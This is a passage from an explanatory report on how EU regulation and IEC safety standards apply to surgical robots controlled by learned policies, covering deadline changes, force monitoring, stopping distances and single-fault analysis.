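- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices.

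The deadline for surgical robots is therefore August 2028, a year later than under the original Act. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay partly by saying that technical standards, and the national bodies that have to assess products, were not ready on time. The Medical Device Regulation already applies in full to new robots, and the postponement does not affect it.

The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit individual AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection. The amendment went further for machinery by moving the machinery law from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write those requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by the same date in August 2028.

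Medical devices remain in Section A, but on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device regulation that would move them to Section B as well. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would also relax the classification of some devices, end fixed five-year recertification and create routes for breakthrough devices.

The revision was still a proposal in September 2026, when experts discussed it at the conference covered in RAPS's *Convergence* (2026). In July, the industry association Pharma Deutschland had praised a draft report from the European Parliament's lead health committee, according to *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies warned that the revision would take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of those companies are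 notified bodies and earn money from assessments, so they have an interest in the outcome.

Their concern still matters for learned controllers. The device regulation already covers risk management, software validation and IT security, so much of the AI Act's protection would remain after the move. But the regulation does not explicitly mention inputs designed to fool a model, or feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If devices leave Section A, requirements on both would have to be added to device law, as the Omnibus requires for machinery. Otherwise a notified body would have to infer them from general wording.

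### What the standards say about motion and force

Manufacturers use technical standards to show that they meet such general requirements. The main one for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published with ISO in 2019. The United States adopted it as a national standard in the AAMI (2020) edition, and a European version followed in 2021. IEC 80601-2-77 adds to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment.

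| Document | Unintended motion | Excessive force | Single faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1, electrical medical equipment | General protection against mechanical hazards | Manufacturer's risk assessment | Basic safety must survive any one fault |
| IEC 80601-2-77, surgical robots | Continuous activation, end stops, protective stops | Manufacturer's risk assessment | As above, including interactions with other equipment |
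| IEC TR 60601-4-1, autonomy | Guidance on how autonomy can lead to hazardous situations | No limit | Guidance on basic safety, no separate fault limit |
| IEC 62304, software | Development process for the control software | No limit | More rigorous process where a software failure could injure |

None of these documents appears to set a limit in newtons for contact with a patient's internal tissue. The forces in IEC 60601-1 are for testing the equipment itself, for example by pushing on its housing with 250 newtons. According to *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019), which the project's leader wrote from the draft, the robot standard has no test methods for mechanical performance, such as accuracy or repeatability. It also has no requirements specific to autonomous robots, because the field needed more experience before making any mandatory.

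IEC 80601-2-77 covers robots that manipulate invasive instruments, and Chinzei lists the catheter robots CorPath and Sensei as examples. The standard therefore covers thrombectomy robots, which the FDA's draft guidance excludes. It does not cover the ultrasound robots that press a probe on the skin, although they can push with 20 newtons or more.

The standard's central requirement on movement is that degraded control of the instrument must not create unacceptable risk. Stearns (2020), an engineer at the testing company Intertek, lists continuous activation among the risk controls, meaning that the robot moves only while a person actively keeps it running and watches it. The dead-man switch in the King's College phantom tests works this way. In keyhole surgery, where the surgeon is looking at the endoscope image, the standard also lets an assistant or nurse watch the arms outside the body.

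Continuous activation helps only if the observer can recognise a wrong movement. Chinzei defines one hazardous situation as a departure from the expected path. With a bone-milling robot, the surgeon approves the path beforehand and can compare the robot's motion with it. A learned policy computes its path as it goes, so the surgeon may have no planned path to compare the motion with. The developer could instead define the permitted region, speed and force, and treat any departure from them as unintended motion.

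A protective stop, as IEC (2019) defines it, halts the robot but allows it to resume, and either a person or the software can trigger it. An independent force monitor could therefore use this function. An annex gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances. In a simple calculation of the same kind, an instrument moving at speed v receives the stop command after a time t₁ and then brakes evenly over a time t₂. It travels

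v(t₁ + t₂/2).

At 50 millimetres per second, with a delay of 85 milliseconds and an assumed braking time of 100 milliseconds, the instrument travels 6.75 millimetres before it stops. On tissue with a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by 1.35 newtons. If a person has to notice the problem and release a button, which takes half a second, the instrument travels another 25 millimetres and the force rises by another 5 newtons.

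### Single faults in a robot that works as designed

Stearns explains that basic safety must hold both in normal use and after a single fault, such as a broken wire or a failed sensor. This approach suits components that either work or fail. A learned policy can command too much force even when every component works and the network computes exactly what its parameters specify. If engineers count the excessive force as the single fault, they may never examine what happens when a sensor fails at the same time.

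It would be safer to treat pushes above the force limit as part of the policy's normal behaviour and then add a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that the policy exceeds its limit in 1 procedure in 100, and that the monitor meant to stop it has a sensor that sticks in 1 procedure in 1,000. If the two events are independent, both happen in 1 procedure in 100,000. But if the policy uses the same sensor, a reading stuck at zero could make it exceed the limit every time. Both would then happen in 1 procedure in 1,000, which is 100 times as often.

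The robot standard also requires manufacturers to consider interactions between devices. Chinzei gives the example of electric cutting equipment, which can disturb the robot's control system. The policy that operated on live rabbits used such equipment, so a manufacturer of a similar robot would need to check whether the current disturbs the motors, the camera image and the policy's movements.

Under the standard, a robot that meets the minimum requirements has acceptable residual risk unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. If a directed search found plausible conditions in which a learned policy exceeded its force limit, that finding would be such evidence, even if the robot had passed every test in the standard.

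### Guidance on autonomy and software

IEC TR 60601-4-1, published in 2017, is a technical report, so manufacturers do not have to follow it. It defines autonomy and gives three ways to estimate the degree of autonomy, but does not show how to convert results between them. The report also includes worked examples of how autonomy affects risk management, including one for a robot that reshapes bone.

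Chinzei stresses the report's conclusion that a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean higher risk. Autonomy can create new ways for a hazardous situation to arise, for instance when an operator loses track of what the machine is doing, but it does not create a new hazard, since a guidewire can perforate an artery whether a person or a machine steers it. In the formula P = P1 × P2, autonomy mainly changes P1, the probability that a dangerous push happens. A manufacturer therefore cannot derive a force limit or a number of tests from the autonomy level.

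IEC 62304 sets out how to develop and maintain medical software, from requirements and design to testing and updates. The process is strictest for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury, which would include most policies that manipulate tissue. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* considers the standard especially relevant to controllers with safety monitors and safe modes. The monitors and safe modes are ordinary programs that an engineer can specify and test line by line.

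The process is less informative about the policy itself. The code that runs a neural network is short and can be free of errors while the network behaves dangerously, because the network's behaviour comes from the training data and the reward. In the thrombectomy simulations, one step at 3 newtons reduced a policy's reward by about as much as half a second of delay, which a code reviewer would not flag as a bug. The manufacturer would have to treat the reward, the demonstrations and the simulator as part of the design, and control changes to them as strictly as changes to the code.

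### What standards bodies are drafting

IEC (2023), the first amendment to the robot standard, followed updates to the general series and left the scope essentially unchanged. A new edition, IEC (2026), reached the draft stage in 2026. Its scope excludes radiotherapy equipment and mentions equipment for planning and visualization, but does not mention autonomy or machine learning.

Other standards work deals with machine learning. In 2023, AAMI and the British Standards Institution published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. IEC committees have started projects on testing AI-enabled medical devices (IEC 63450) and evaluating their performance (IEC 63521), and European committees are writing standards to support the AI Act. These projects cover either AI in general or all medical AI, much of which interprets images and has no physical contact with patients.

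Requirements on force would fit better in the robot standard. A single limit in newtons would make little sense because tissues differ too much, but the standard could specify how manufacturers measure and report peak force. Notified bodies and the FDA could then compare robots even while researchers disagree about the injury threshold.
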